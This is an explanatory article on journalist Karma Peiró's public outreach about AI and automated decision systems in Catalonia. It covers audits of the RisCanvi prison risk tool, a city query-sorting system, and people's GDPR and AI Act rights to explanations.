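# Karma Peiró's talks and public outreach on AI, data and citizen rights

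## Who is Karma Peiró, and to whom does she speak about AI?

Karma Peiró is a Barcelona journalist who has specialised in information and communication technology since 1995. She lectures, gives interviews and writes articles about artificial intelligence (AI), open data and digital rights, often for people who do not build the technology. She co-founded the Visualization for Transparency Foundation (ViT), which promotes open data so that citizens can hold public institutions to account, and she has taught at several Catalan universities. She sits, or has sat, on bodies that advise on the ethics of AI. In 2019 the Catalan government gave her a DonaTIC award, a prize for women in information technology, in the outreach category.

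### Algorithms, automated decisions and open data

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result. When a supermarket offers three cartons of milk for the price of two, the till runs an algorithm that counts the cartons, divides by three, ignores the remainder and takes off the price of that many cartons. A person wrote that rule, and any customer can check it against the receipt. In much of what is now called AI, nobody wrote the rule. Engineers feed a program many past cases, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its results fit those cases. Even the engineers may then struggle to explain why it produced a particular result.

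An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation for someone else to use in deciding. Peiró's Catalan texts shorten the term to ADA. For example, when a woman asks her bank for a loan, a program may use her income, debts and repayment history to calculate a score, and the bank refuses the loan if the score is too low. The refusal may go out at once, or an employee may look at the score before signing it. The definition rightly covers both cases, because an employee who signs nearly everything the program recommends is hardly deciding anything herself. (When a human official or professional formally makes the decision on the software's advice, the usual name is decision support.) The algorithm is only one part of the system, which also includes the choices people at the bank made about which facts should count and where to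 set the cutoff.

Open data are data that their holder, usually a public body, publishes for anyone to use. If a city publishes its bus timetables and the positions of its buses online in a form computers can read, any programmer can build an app that tells passengers when the next bus will come, and a reporter can find out whether buses run late more often in poorer districts. The reporter could examine an automated decision system in much the same way, but only if the body that uses it publishes figures on what the system decided and for which groups of people. The loan applicant's repayment record is personal data, and people can argue for open data without wanting that record online.

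### From early internet magazines to AI

Peiró started out in 1992 at Televisión Española, the Spanish state broadcaster, and came to the internet three years later through Servicom, a pioneer in selling connections to private users. This account of her career comes from CCCB's *Karma Peiró*, a biography for the 2015 edition of Kosmopolis, a festival at Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (the CCCB). In 1995 she coordinated the magazine *Web* for the Godó publishing group. In 1998 she coordinated a first international congress on electronic publications and became editor-in-chief of *en.red.ando*, a magazine about the internet and new technologies. She directed and presented the programme *Bits de Nit* on the public station Catalunya Ràdio in 2004 and 2005. From 2007 she was a community manager, handling a news outlet's dealings with its readers online, first at the newspaper *La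 Vanguardia* and then, until 2012, at 324.cat, the news portal of Catalan public television and radio.

She was later executive editor of NacióDigital, the main digital news outlet in Catalan according to *Karma Peiró*, from the Spanish health economics association AES. AES gives no years for the job, but she probably held it between 2015 and April 2020. The 2015 biography does not mention it, and by April 2020 *Peiró Karma* (2020), a profile on the site of Metropolis, an international association of large cities, described her as an independent journalist.

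Peiró's first recorded work on automated decisions is the chapter on Spain in a European survey, which her Metropolis profile dates to 2018. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch coordinated the survey with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. She then wrote the research chapter of *Intel·ligència Artificial* (2020), the Catalan data protection authority's report on automated decisions in Catalonia. By then she had covered technology for 25 years, mostly for general audiences, so her preparation differed from an engineer's or a lawyer's.

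Peiró then co-founded the ViT foundation with Xaquín Veira, its president, a visual journalist who, according to Universidad Pablo de Olavide's *Researchers*, led the visuals team at *The Guardian*. The Org's *Karma Peiró* dates her directorship from September 2020. The Org aggregates staff profiles and is not a strong source, but the date is consistent with the Metropolis profile, which is five months older and doesn't mention the foundation. Her title varies between biographies, but the titles seem to describe the same job. She is chief executive on the Pablo de Olavide page, co-director in CCCB Lab's *Karma Peiró*, and executive director in *Karma Peiró* from CTG UAlbany, a centre for technology in government at the University at Albany, in New York State.

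The CTG UAlbany biography also has the fullest list of her prizes. It mistranslates the category of her DonaTIC award as "Disclosure". The Catalan word is *divulgació*, which means explaining specialised knowledge to a wide public. An association of women journalists honoured her in 2020 for using data to report on sexist violence, and Barcelona City Council gave its Montserrat Roig award to an investigation by Peiró and three colleagues into violence against children.

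### Which posts she holds now

Her biographies need careful dating. Barcelona Metròpolis' *Karma Peiró* (2022), on the site of the city council's magazine, is marked as updated in October 2022. But it says, in nearly the same words as the 2015 biography, that she coordinates technology communities for the council and runs monthly sessions at the CCCB, and it doesn't mention ViT. Four months earlier, UPC's *Data in Automatic Decision Making* (2022), which announced a lecture by her at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), Barcelona's technical university, had introduced her as ViT's co-founder and director. The lecture notice is surely the better guide to what she was doing that year.

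Her best-documented post is a seat on the advisory council of the OEIAC, the Catalan observatory of ethics in AI at the University of Girona. The observatory produces checklists that organisations can use to assess their own AI systems, and it trains people to use them. Its annual report for 2025 lists her among the council's twenty members, and she is the only one identified there as a journalist. The observatory's web page *Functioning* still listed her in June 2026.

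The UPC's ethics committee, set up in April 2020, reviews research projects before they begin. It handled 49 requests in 2024, up from six in its first year. Comitè d'Ètica UPC's *Memòria Anual d'Activitats 2024* (2025) lists Peiró as one of nine members from outside the university, again the only journalist among them. Itziar de Lecuona, a bioethicist, and Ulises Cortés, a computer scientist, belong to both bodies, and the observatory's director, Albert Sabater, sits on the UPC committee. Peiró's two seats are therefore better evidence of her standing in one Catalan AI ethics circle than of two separate endorsements.

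The dates of her other posts are less clear. CTG UAlbany lists her on the advisory council of a project about public libraries, civic engagement and AI. *Karma Peiró*, a biography on the Government of Catalonia's heritage site, also lists her as an advisory board member for a digital justice programme at the charity Oxfam Intermón and a member of Algorights, a network that promotes human rights in AI.

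| Post | Earliest date attached to it | Latest date attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Director of ViT | September 2020 (The Org) | June 2022 (UPC) |
| Co-director, master's in Visual Tools to Empower Citizens, Girona | June 2022 (UPC) | June 2022 (UPC) |
| Advisory council of the OEIAC | June 2022 (UPC) | June 2026 (OEIAC) |
| Ethics committee of the UPC | June 2022 (UPC) | End of 2024 (Comitè d'Ètica UPC) |
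| Ethical advisory board of INTELCOMP, a European research project | June 2022 (UPC) | June 2022 (UPC) |
| Advisory council of the Albany libraries project | None (CTG UAlbany) | None (CTG UAlbany) |
| Advisory board of Oxfam Intermón's digital justice programme | None (Government of Catalonia) | None (Government of Catalonia) |

Only the OEIAC seat has a date from 2026. She may well still hold most of the others, since the last column shows when each role was confirmed, not when she left it. Two further roles appear only in undated profiles. CTG UAlbany describes her as a doctoral candidate at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and The Org describes her as a visiting researcher at Albany.

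### The record of her appearances

In the 2010s, Peiró helped to put on public events about data journalism, which is reporting that finds, checks or tells a story by analysing data. In May 2013 she and the investigative journalist Mar Cabra organised a first conference on data journalism and open data at the CCCB. By 2015 she was coordinating monthly sessions on the subject there. At that year's Kosmopolis festival, she took part in the presentation of projects from a data journalism hackathon, where small teams build something in a short time. Her role at the conference and the monthly sessions was to bring people together, and CCCB's account of them contains nothing about AI.

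Peiró was interviewed on the telephone podcast *La Trucada* ("The Call"), in which the journalist João França talks unhurriedly with one guest for a good hour. They discussed the presence of AI in many areas of daily life and its benefits, risks and biases, according to Accent Obert's *La trucada, with Karma Peiró*. Accent Obert belongs to Fundació .cat, the foundation behind the .cat internet domain, which was recommending good Catalan-language content to the general public. The notice is undated, but it mentions that Peiró had recently been working on automated decision algorithms. This suggests 2018 or later, when she was researching them for the European survey and the Catalan report.

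In 2022 she turned to specialists. The UPC planned her lecture on data in automatic decision making for the morning of 8 June, in English, in a university hall and by video link. The notice lists data bias, data explainability, transparency, responsibility, privacy and equity as topics. It also has a line postponing the lecture to October, with no day given. AES, an association of health economists, had her as a speaker at its conference the same year. Health economists work with large sets of patient and spending data, so the invitation is easy to understand. Her biography on the association's site lists her current interests as AI, open data and algorithmic transparency (public access to information about which systems are in use, for what purpose, with what data and with what results). It has no title or summary for her talk, so it is unclear what she told the conference.

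On Friday 19 May 2023 she was due to return to the UPC to speak in a lecture series run by its ethics committee, of which she was a member. The session was scheduled for two hours, in person and online, with free registration. The flyer gave the title as *Data provenance and data context to ensure transparency and accountability* (Comitè d'Ètica UPC, 2023). Provenance here means where data came from and who collected it, and context means the circumstances in which they collected it. Neither announcement makes clear whether this was the previous year's lecture under a new title or a second lecture.

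CTG UAlbany lists her as a member of the libraries project's advisory council but does not describe any lecture, so her link with Albany is more an advisory role than a speaking one.

### What can be heard, and what only the programmes record

Of the AI appearances above, *La Trucada* is the only one with a recording that Accent Obert directs its readers to. The evidence for the UPC and AES events consists of announcements and a speaker's biography. An announcement can show that organisers wanted Peiró to speak on a subject and that she agreed, but not what her position was. For example, listing "explainability" as a topic doesn't show whether she thinks a public body should never use a system whose results it cannot explain, or that regular checks on those results would be enough. When organisers move the date, as in June 2022, it is uncertain whether the event even took place.

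The 2023 title goes a little further by claiming that knowing where data came from helps make AI transparent and the people who use it accountable. But few people at an ethics lecture would dispute that. We would need her own words to learn how much she thinks provenance can achieve by itself, which is the more interesting question.

An account of her views therefore has to rely on recorded interviews, reports of her talks and her own writing. It will favour what she tells general readers and listeners over what she tells engineers or health economists, to whom she may well concede more or press harder. It also risks presenting old opinions as current. She did her research for the 2020 report before chatbots were in everyday use, so a judgement she made then about scoring systems should be dated and does not automatically apply to the AI of 2026.

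Her own articles are the most reliable source. The summary of *The Cambrian Age of Journalism*, on the CCCB Lab site, describes the great challenge as making data processing democratic, so that citizens understand what "Big Data" can do and use it in their own interests. Her later article for Barcelona Metròpolis, *Smart, sustainable and ethical cities*, opens by predicting that AI systems will become steadily more affordable, weigh heavily in decisions and make the complexity of a city easier to manage.

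## What does she tell citizens about the benefits and risks of automated decisions?

Peiró gave her fullest answer in January 2020, in the second chapter of the report on automated decisions from the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades. She writes that society can't keep advancing unless it trusts technology. But she thinks people can trust it sensibly only when they know its benefits and risks and can judge how much of it they want in their lives. She explains those benefits and risks mostly through examples.

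### Fifty examples from ten fields

The chapter gives more than fifty examples from health, justice, education, banking, commerce, social services, employment, cybersecurity, communication and computer vision. About thirty academic researchers, entrepreneurs and other professionals helped Peiró without pay. The rest of the report, including the legal analysis and the final recommendations, is the Authority's work, not Peiró's.

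Peiró wrote the survey for general readers and chose examples that would help them understand. She admits that she must have left out many interesting projects, so the number of examples doesn't show how common automated decision systems were in Catalonia. Many of the fifty were still research projects or trials. She didn't measure how accurate the systems were, and the performance figures often come from the people who built them. For example, the promoters of UBinding, a reading programme for children with dyslexia, say that it helps 90% of pupils to read more fluently within seven or eight months. Many children read better after eight more months of school anyway, and the chapter gives no comparison group, so the figure means little.

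### How the harm arises

Peiró starts with a company that asks job applicants for their email password so that software can search their private messages and decide whether they suit the job. Her example comes from DigitalMinds, a Finnish recruitment firm with about twenty large corporations as clients. Its software also searched candidates' Facebook and Twitter accounts for traits such as introversion. The candidates consent, at least on paper, but Peiró asks her readers what they would do if it were the job of their lives. Few people in that position would feel free to refuse.

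Most of her list concerns bias. Jordi Vitrià, a computer scientist at the University of Barcelona, gave her the simplest case. If a bank refused to lend to women for thirty years and then trains a program on those decisions, the program will go on refusing them. Something similar happened at St George's, a London medical school, in the 1980s. The vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to sift about 2,500 applications a year by imitating earlier decisions. Its marks matched the professors' in 90 to 95% of cases, and Franglen concluded that it could replace them at this tedious stage. Four years later the school noticed how little diversity there was among its candidates. The program had matched the professors so closely because it had copied their prejudices, and each year it had shut out about sixty people for having non-European surnames or being women.

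Peiró gives a similar example from Amazon, whose recruitment tool marked down CVs that contained the word "woman" because it had learned from ten years of CVs in a mostly male profession.

Bias can also come from the way people collect data or respond to results. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who has written several articles with Peiró, points out that recorded crime may be higher in a district simply because more police patrol it. People tend to click on the first search results, and the search engine may treat those clicks as proof that these results are the best. Results that the page leaves out get no clicks. Social network users can end up in a "filter bubble", where they see only more of what they liked before, and Peiró warns that this can become addictive.

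She isn't always strict enough with her experts. Baeza-Yates suggests that having more female than male nurses may be a good bias, because of women's empathy with patients. Peiró doesn't challenge him, although a page earlier she complained about software that associated men with doctors and women with nurses.

She acknowledges that algorithms have an advantage over a tired or bad-tempered official because they treat the same case the same way every time. This consistency also means that a mistake in the rule affects everyone the rule applies to.

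The chapter closes with problems that nobody had solved by 2020, including who should answer for an error. Karina Gibert, an AI researcher, told Peiró that the designer is responsible if the system keeps its original design. But a system that keeps adapting to its own results may eventually make recommendations its designer never imagined. Gibert wants auditors to determine whether the fault lay in the description of the problem, the design, the programming or the system's later adaptation. Núria Oliver, another AI researcher, asks how secure these systems are against attack, and what will happen when an algorithm knows us better than we know ourselves and can steer us without our noticing.

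Peiró thinks that we neglect trust and transparency. People now open their homes to strangers because they trust an app, but she argues that they have lost much of that trust because of scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that illegally handled the data of fifty million people. She mostly sees opacity instead of transparency, and she takes four causes of it from Oliver. Companies protect their algorithms as intellectual property, public bodies don't care enough about openness, citizens know too little to follow an explanation, and deep learning (which uses many layers of artificial neurons) produces results that are hard for anyone to explain. These causes need different remedies, since a government could order its own departments to publish more but couldn't make a deep learning system simple that way.

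### RisCanvi: estimating the risk of reoffending

RisCanvi, a protocol for estimating how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, is the best case for testing her account because auditors have since measured some of what she could describe but not measure. The Catalan government commissioned it from a research group led by Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist at the University of Barcelona, and prisons across Catalonia have used it since 2009. Staff assess each prisoner on 43 factors, and a formula combines them into a risk level.

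Pueyo explained to Peiró that when a prisoner asks for leave to visit family and RisCanvi gives a red signal, the prisoner still goes out, but staff add daily checks, an electronic bracelet or contact with a relative. A treatment board reviews every result and can raise or lower the risk level if it gives its reasons, so in Peiró's terms RisCanvi is decision support.

She knew that reporters at ProPublica had found COMPAS, a similar program in the United States, to be biased against black defendants. In Catalonia, she wrote, no research had yet shown bias that harmed inmates, and Carlos Castillo, a computing researcher who had studied such systems, told her that they worked rather well. But one of her two sources had designed RisCanvi. She quotes no prisoner or defence lawyer about it and gives no error rates.

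Those came four years later in Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi that used official prison records. One of its measures is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prisoner who later reoffended had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen prisoner who didn't. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect system would give 1. The table shows Dribia's results for RisCanvi's full assessment.

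| What RisCanvi tries to predict | AUC | Rated high risk, among prisoners who did it | Rated high risk, among prisoners who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against oneself | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Violence inside prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Breaking the terms of a sentence | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |
| Any reoffending | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |

These scores are not unusual, since Dribia gives COMPAS 0.7. But they leave room for a great many errors. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 prisoners will commit a new violent offence, which is roughly the low rate of reoffending that Dribia mentions. RisCanvi would rate about 14 of the 50 as high risk and the other 36 as medium or low. It would also rate as high risk about 94 of the 950 who won't commit one. So only about one in eight of the prisoners with a red signal would go on to reoffend violently. (Dribia looked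 at the ratings alone, and staff may of course keep an eye on a medium-risk prisoner too.)

Peiró presented RisCanvi primarily as an aid to decisions about prisoners' leave. The closest outcome Dribia measured was breaking the terms of a sentence, which the system predicted worst. A shorter screening version gave a high rating to none of the prisoners who went on to break those terms. Such breaches are hard to predict because they are rare, at about 0.5%, but that difficulty is also a good reason not to rely on the score.

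Her statement about bias is better supported. Dribia found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full assessment. The screening version, however, more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. This bias is easy to overlook because it makes nobody's record look worse, but it means a prisoner in danger may not get help.

Pueyo had also told Peiró that updates every three years made RisCanvi more precise. Dribia found its accuracy similar to 2017, or slightly better, and thought it could be much better. A newer kind of model could let the prisons give a high rating to 10 to 20 percentage points more of the prisoners who go on to reoffend, without raising more false alarms. The existing software had no documentation, so any query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. Dribia recommended publishing the code and checking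 accuracy and bias at least every six months.

The auditing company Eticas was much harsher, calling RisCanvi neither reliable nor fair in *Automating (In)Justice*. Eticas interviewed prisoners and staff. It also compared data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, as Desmarais (2024) reported in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*. Pueyo objected that RisCanvi had changed substantially since then. In 2016, for example, it began to distinguish between types of reoffending. Dribia's official data are more recent and therefore better evidence of RisCanvi's accuracy. But Eticas also learned from its interviews that prisoners lacked awareness of the system and of their own ratings, which makes it hard for them to challenge those ratings.

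Eticas also reports that staff change RisCanvi's result in fewer than 5% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes professionals agreeing with the algorithm in the great majority of cases. This could mean that the ratings are mostly sensible, or that the board rarely examines them closely. Pueyo presented the duty to give reasons for a change as a safeguard, but it also makes it easier to agree with the algorithm. Too much deference would not necessarily hurt prisoners, though, because Castillo Ocaranza, the researcher Peiró had consulted, finds RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials.

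### MARIO and the benefits for a city

Peiró is more hopeful in *Smart, sustainable and ethical cities*, her 2022 article for Barcelona City Council's magazine. She imagines drone taxis over Montjuïc in 2040, but most of her examples already existed. Cameras estimate how full the beaches are by comparing each image with one of empty sand. The council's social services receive about 50,000 first visits a year, and software suggests suitable help for each case to the more than 700 professionals who handle them. In Gavà, near Barcelona, a virtual assistant helped residents apply for aid by mobile phone. She thinks the challenge is to achieve "technological humanism", which means putting technology at the service of people. She fears that people will lose faith in their institutions if this fails.

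Her best example of an everyday benefit is MARIO, which sorts residents' queries to the city council by subject. A mistake usually delays a reply rather than depriving someone of prison leave. City sources told her that staff used to have to reassign 50% of requests, and that the success rate with AI is over 85%.

Reassignments may not have fallen from 50% to less than 15%, because the two figures may measure different things. The old figure describes what happened to requests in the office, where a clerk might pass one on because it was in the wrong category, it raised two separate problems, or a department's duties had changed. The new figure may only measure how often MARIO picks the category that a person had picked for the same query. A request could count as a success on that test and still be reassigned twice.

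The meaning of MARIO's 85% success rate also depends on whose choices it is measured against. If they are the clerks' first choices, half of which supposedly needed correcting, a high rate would partly mean that MARIO repeats their mistakes, much as Franglen's program did. An 85% match with the final, corrected choices would be impressive. The council could settle this by publishing the share of requests that staff now reassign. MARIO is probably an improvement, but the article doesn't show how large.

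### What she says about generative AI

In the slides for *Patrimoni cultural i IA* (2024), a talk in Barcelona on cultural heritage, Peiró classifies generative AI as a form of deep learning and urges people to stop thinking of machines as human. She sees uses for AI in protecting monuments from earthquakes and climate change, but lists the risk that too much AI will make culture more uniform. She also uses the example of an app that undresses people in photographs to ask how far reality can be falsified.

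In an interview included in the journalism thesis *Anàlisi de la implantació d'eines d'intel·ligència artificial en la comunicació interna* (Gómez de Porras, 2025), Peiró described a marketing class in which students, many of them from Latin America, asked an image generator for a Peruvian couple and got a folkloric cliché. She said a company that used such a picture to advertise Peru could expect complaints from Peruvians. This is only one anecdote, and later tools may well do better, but she suggests the same cause as in 2020, which is that the program learned from material full of old stereotypes.

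She advises people not to use these tools for anything where they couldn't spot a mistake. Somebody who knows nothing about data analysis, for example, shouldn't ask a chatbot to do it. This is sound advice for a company about to publish the result. But if people followed it strictly, they couldn't use a chatbot for what many of them most want, which is help with things they don't understand.

She also called it a real mistake to leave people out of the decision process altogether, and gave the example of social aid granted with no official involved. The case of RisCanvi suggests that including people is not enough, because a board takes part in that process and rarely changes anything.

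### Is technology neither good nor bad?

In her article for Barcelona City Council, Peiró writes that technology is "neither good nor bad" and that its good or bad consequences come from how we use it. She had been more careful in 2020, when she wrote that algorithms are neither good nor bad but not neutral either, because they use data, which have biases. In the 2025 interview she again emphasized use, citing the AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras.

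Jaume-Palasí and Peralta take a very different view in *Les societats en l'era de l'automatització*. They treat AI as a kind of infrastructure, like streets, which makes some lives easier and others harder because of the way people have designed it. If the green light for pedestrians is very short, cars flow better but older people struggle to cross, even if nobody misuses the traffic light. They argue that an AI system similarly promotes one value at the expense of others, and that someone has to choose which value to promote, which data to include and how old the data may be.

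RisCanvi supports them. A score becomes a red signal only above some cutoff, and Dribia concluded that no cutoff does well on every measure. The present ones keep false alarms fairly low but miss many of the prisoners who reoffend. Pueyo told Desmarais that the people in charge can shift this balance to release more or fewer prisoners. A prison psychologist who uses RisCanvi as intended still applies that choice, probably without knowing who made it. Peiró could reply that setting a cutoff is also a use of technology. But if "use" includes designing and running a system, her claim is true of any tool and no longer helps anyone find the source of a harm.

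She would probably concede much of this. The same article calls for involving citizens from the moment someone first thinks of an AI system, because this will "always" do more good than consulting them once the design is finished. That advice makes sense only if design already settles something important, and it is better than the slogan. In the interview she made a more practical suggestion, which was to have a small, mixed group of employees try a new tool for about three weeks and record its errors, then widen the trial in stages and tell everyone the results.

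This would work well for office software, where the people who test the tool are also the people it affects. It would work less well for a program that sorts CVs, because the rejected applicants never use it. And "always" is too strong, since a council can consult residents and then ignore them. Jaume-Palasí and Peralta raise a harder problem: software may sort people into groups that match no familiar social category, and the members may not know that they belong to one. Such groups are hard to consult. For RisCanvi, at least, the people to consult would be easy to identify: prisoners, their lawyers, victims of crime and the staff who assess the 43 factors.

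## What does she say people should ask when an algorithm affects them?

Peiró's clearest answer comes from her January 2020 chapter for the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades. She wants people to be able to decide for themselves what to do when an automated decision system harms or discriminates against them. For that, she writes, they need to know which laws and public bodies protect them, and how to get someone to review the system's criteria and correct the biases in its data. She ends the chapter by urging citizens to demand AI that is open to audits and to requests for explanation.

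Peiró says that people can ask how a system that discriminates against them reached its result, but for now they won't get an answer. Many of these systems are "black boxes", whose results even their makers can't explain. Her examples include machine translation, medical diagnosis and financial fraud detection.

She offers one way round this, which she takes from the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter. Wachter expects companies, governments and police forces to keep their formulas secret, citing intellectual property or public safety, so she proposes "counterfactual" explanations, which describe what would have happened if one fact had been different. Someone refused a mortgage could ask whether the bank would have approved it if she earned 10,000 euros more a year. A rejected job applicant could ask whether a master's degree would have got him the job. The bank can answer by changing one number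 and running the program again, without revealing the formula or even understanding it. This is the most practical idea in Peiró's account because it turns a general demand for explanations into a question that an ordinary employee could answer.

### A decision, or advice to the person who decides?

Whom to ask depends on who made the decision. Peiró introduces the problem by recounting a conversation in Barcelona with Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who has written about harmful algorithms. O'Neil asked Peiró whether she could decide that a child was about to suffer abuse at home. O'Neil said developers in the United States had built a program called Aura to do that. Peiró asked how a machine could determine that before anything had happened, and O'Neil replied that it couldn't. Aura was a trial that never went into use.

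Peiró wrote that Catalonia had not gone that far. All the experts she consulted told her that software decided alone only where no one's life was at risk. In medicine, the courts and some parts of education, it helped the doctor, judge or teacher, who made the final decision.

But she saw that this arrangement is harder to maintain when there are too many cases for people to read. The AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras told her that a personnel department receiving a thousand CVs a month lets software make a first selection and reads only the CVs that pass. The company can truthfully say that a person makes every appointment. But the software only gave advice about the shortlisted applicants, while it made the decision for everyone else, because no person saw their CVs. It therefore makes more sense to apply Peiró's distinction to each person than to each system.

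López de Mántaras was more optimistic about medicine. He told her that the best doctor misreads 5 or 6% of mammograms and the algorithm 6 or 7%, but that together they get only 0.5% wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same patient in roughly 0.3 to 0.4% of cases. So his figure requires that the doctor and the software hardly ever misread the same image, and that the correct reading prevails whenever they disagree, which is a lot to expect of a busy hospital.

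It is also where decision support often fails. In *Algoritmes i intel·ligència artificial al sector públic*, a guide for the Catalan federation of organisations Lafede.cat, Jiménez Arandia (2024) agrees with Peiró that most public-sector systems support officials instead of replacing them. But he points out that people tend to trust machines too much, which is a problem when the machine is wrong.

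### An applicant at a social services centre

In the same part of the chapter, Peiró writes that when many people in the same circumstances apply for social aid, the automated system decides. In her main example, however, the program only suggests help for people who come to Barcelona's social services, and the social worker was free to ignore it when she wrote. The program learned from 300,000 records that social workers write after each interview, describing what the person asked for, what the problem was and what help the centre offered. Only three of the city's 40 centres had used it at that time.

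Lluís Torrens, then the council's director of social innovation, told Peiró that the program's recommendations were more accurate than the professionals' own because they varied less. Less variation is fairer, since two families with the same troubles shouldn't get different help because they saw different social workers, but it isn't the same as more accuracy. Torrens also told her that the council had never evaluated its social aid, so nobody knew whether it had worked. Families who stopped coming might have solved their problem, given up or left the city. The program had therefore learned what social workers usually offer, whether or not it helps.

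Suppose a woman comes to one of these centres because she is behind with her rent. She also looks after her father, who has dementia, and has cut her working hours to do it. The social worker records a request for money and a debt problem. The program suggests an emergency payment and debt advice, the social worker agrees, and nobody mentions home care for her father.

Peiró's chapter suggests several questions this woman could ask, though it doesn't list them. The best first question is what the social worker wrote down, because even a good program will suggest the wrong help if the record leaves out the father. She could also ask where else the council got information about her. Torrens wanted to combine social services records with data on families' income, pensions and other benefits, and he hoped to use linked records to detect violence at home. Someone who came about her rent might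 reasonably want to know whether the council would also use her answers for that.

Wachter's method works well for questioning the suggestion itself. She can ask what the program would have suggested if the record had mentioned her father. If the answer is home care, she has found the mistake and knows what to ask for next. She should then ask the social worker whether he had formed his own view before he saw the suggestion, and why he agreed with it. She could also ask how often he and his colleagues reject the suggestions, although he may not be able to tell her.

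An appeal is harder because this woman may have no decision to appeal against. Spanish administrative law obliges public bodies to give reasons for decisions that limit people's rights or legitimate interests, and people can challenge those decisions, but nobody refused her home care. It never came up. She needs a second person at the centre to look at her whole situation, preferably before seeing what the program suggested.

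### What she can insist on

The law entitles people to answers to some of these questions. Under article 15 of the GDPR, the woman can get a copy of her personal data from the council and learn what the council uses the data for and who receives it. She has this right whether software or a person made the decision. If the record is wrong or incomplete, she can have it corrected.

Her right to an explanation is less certain. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then she can usually obtain human intervention, present her case and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Neither provision seems to help her if a social worker actually makes the decision.

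The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who then failed to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't escape article 22 just by putting a person at the end of the process. Like the Catalan authority in 2020, the Court also treated the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains.

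The Barcelona woman's case then depends on how social workers use the suggestions. She can argue that the program in effect decides if they accept nearly all of them, but probably not if they often choose something else. The council would have to count how often they reject a suggestion, and she has no easy way to do that herself.

A second ruling, in February 2025, settled what a good explanation should contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. The Catalan authority had thought in 2020 that the binding part of the GDPR required only general information about how a system works. The Court went further and held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach that result. Neither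 a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. That is very close to the question Peiró had borrowed from Wachter five years earlier. If a company claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

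Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would suit the woman better, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, but the council might reply that its program suggests services and doesn't judge eligibility.

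She will probably also have to wait. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and she would be unwise to rely on it if the rules that define those systems do not yet apply.

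| Right | Does it cover a suggestion that a social worker reviews? | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| Access to her data (GDPR, article 15) | Yes | A copy of the data, their purposes and who receives them |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, article 15) | Only if the social worker relies heavily on the suggestion | How her data led to the result |
| Human review (GDPR, article 22) | Only if the social worker relies heavily on the suggestion | A person to reconsider the case and a chance to contest the result |
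| Explanation of AI's role (AI Act, article 86) | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the decision affects her seriously | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, probably from December 2027 |

These rights are a little odd, since someone turned away by an official gets none of the extra ones. Bringas Colmenarejo (2025), in *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information and an Explanation*, asks why automated decisions should carry duties that equivalent human ones do not. One good reason is that a bad program may affect everyone in a city, not just the people one official deals with. That is a reason to supervise programs more closely, but it doesn't show that someone turned away by a program needs a better explanation than someone turned away by an official.

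### Three kinds of opacity

Even a right that applies in full may not produce a useful answer, because the algorithm may be opaque. According to Barcelona city council's summary of a debate there on 16 December 2020, *Intel·ligència artificial, algoritmes, transparència*, Núria Oliver distinguished deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of knowledge and the complexity of the systems themselves as causes of opacity. Peiró's chapter had already taken these three causes, and a fourth, from Oliver.

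The law can do most about deliberate secrecy, and Oliver said that only regulation, not self-regulation, would protect people's fundamental rights. Lack of knowledge is harder to remedy. In *La transparencia de las administraciones públicas en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, Ferrer-Sapena and Sánchez-Arnau (2025) point out that it is very difficult even to explain to the public why a neural network is harder to explain than a simple model with clearly defined variables. They want public bodies to offer simplified information about the risks instead. That seems sensible, since the woman with the rent arrears needs to know that the record left out her father, not what a neural network is.

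Complexity causes a more serious problem, because a clear explanation may still be wrong. One common method, which the Catalan authority describes in its part of the 2020 report, is to build a simpler model that imitates the results of the first and then explain the simpler one. The authority warns that a useful model of this kind may still give the wrong explanation for a particular case. For example, two programs may both refuse a man a loan, one because of his debts and the other because of his postcode. If the bank uses the second program but explains the first, he will pay off his debts and still be refused.

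Wachter's questions avoid this mistake as long as the bank tests them on the program it actually uses. The answer is then true but may be incomplete. Perhaps either earning 10,000 euros more or living two streets away would have got him the loan, but the bank can choose to tell him only about his salary.

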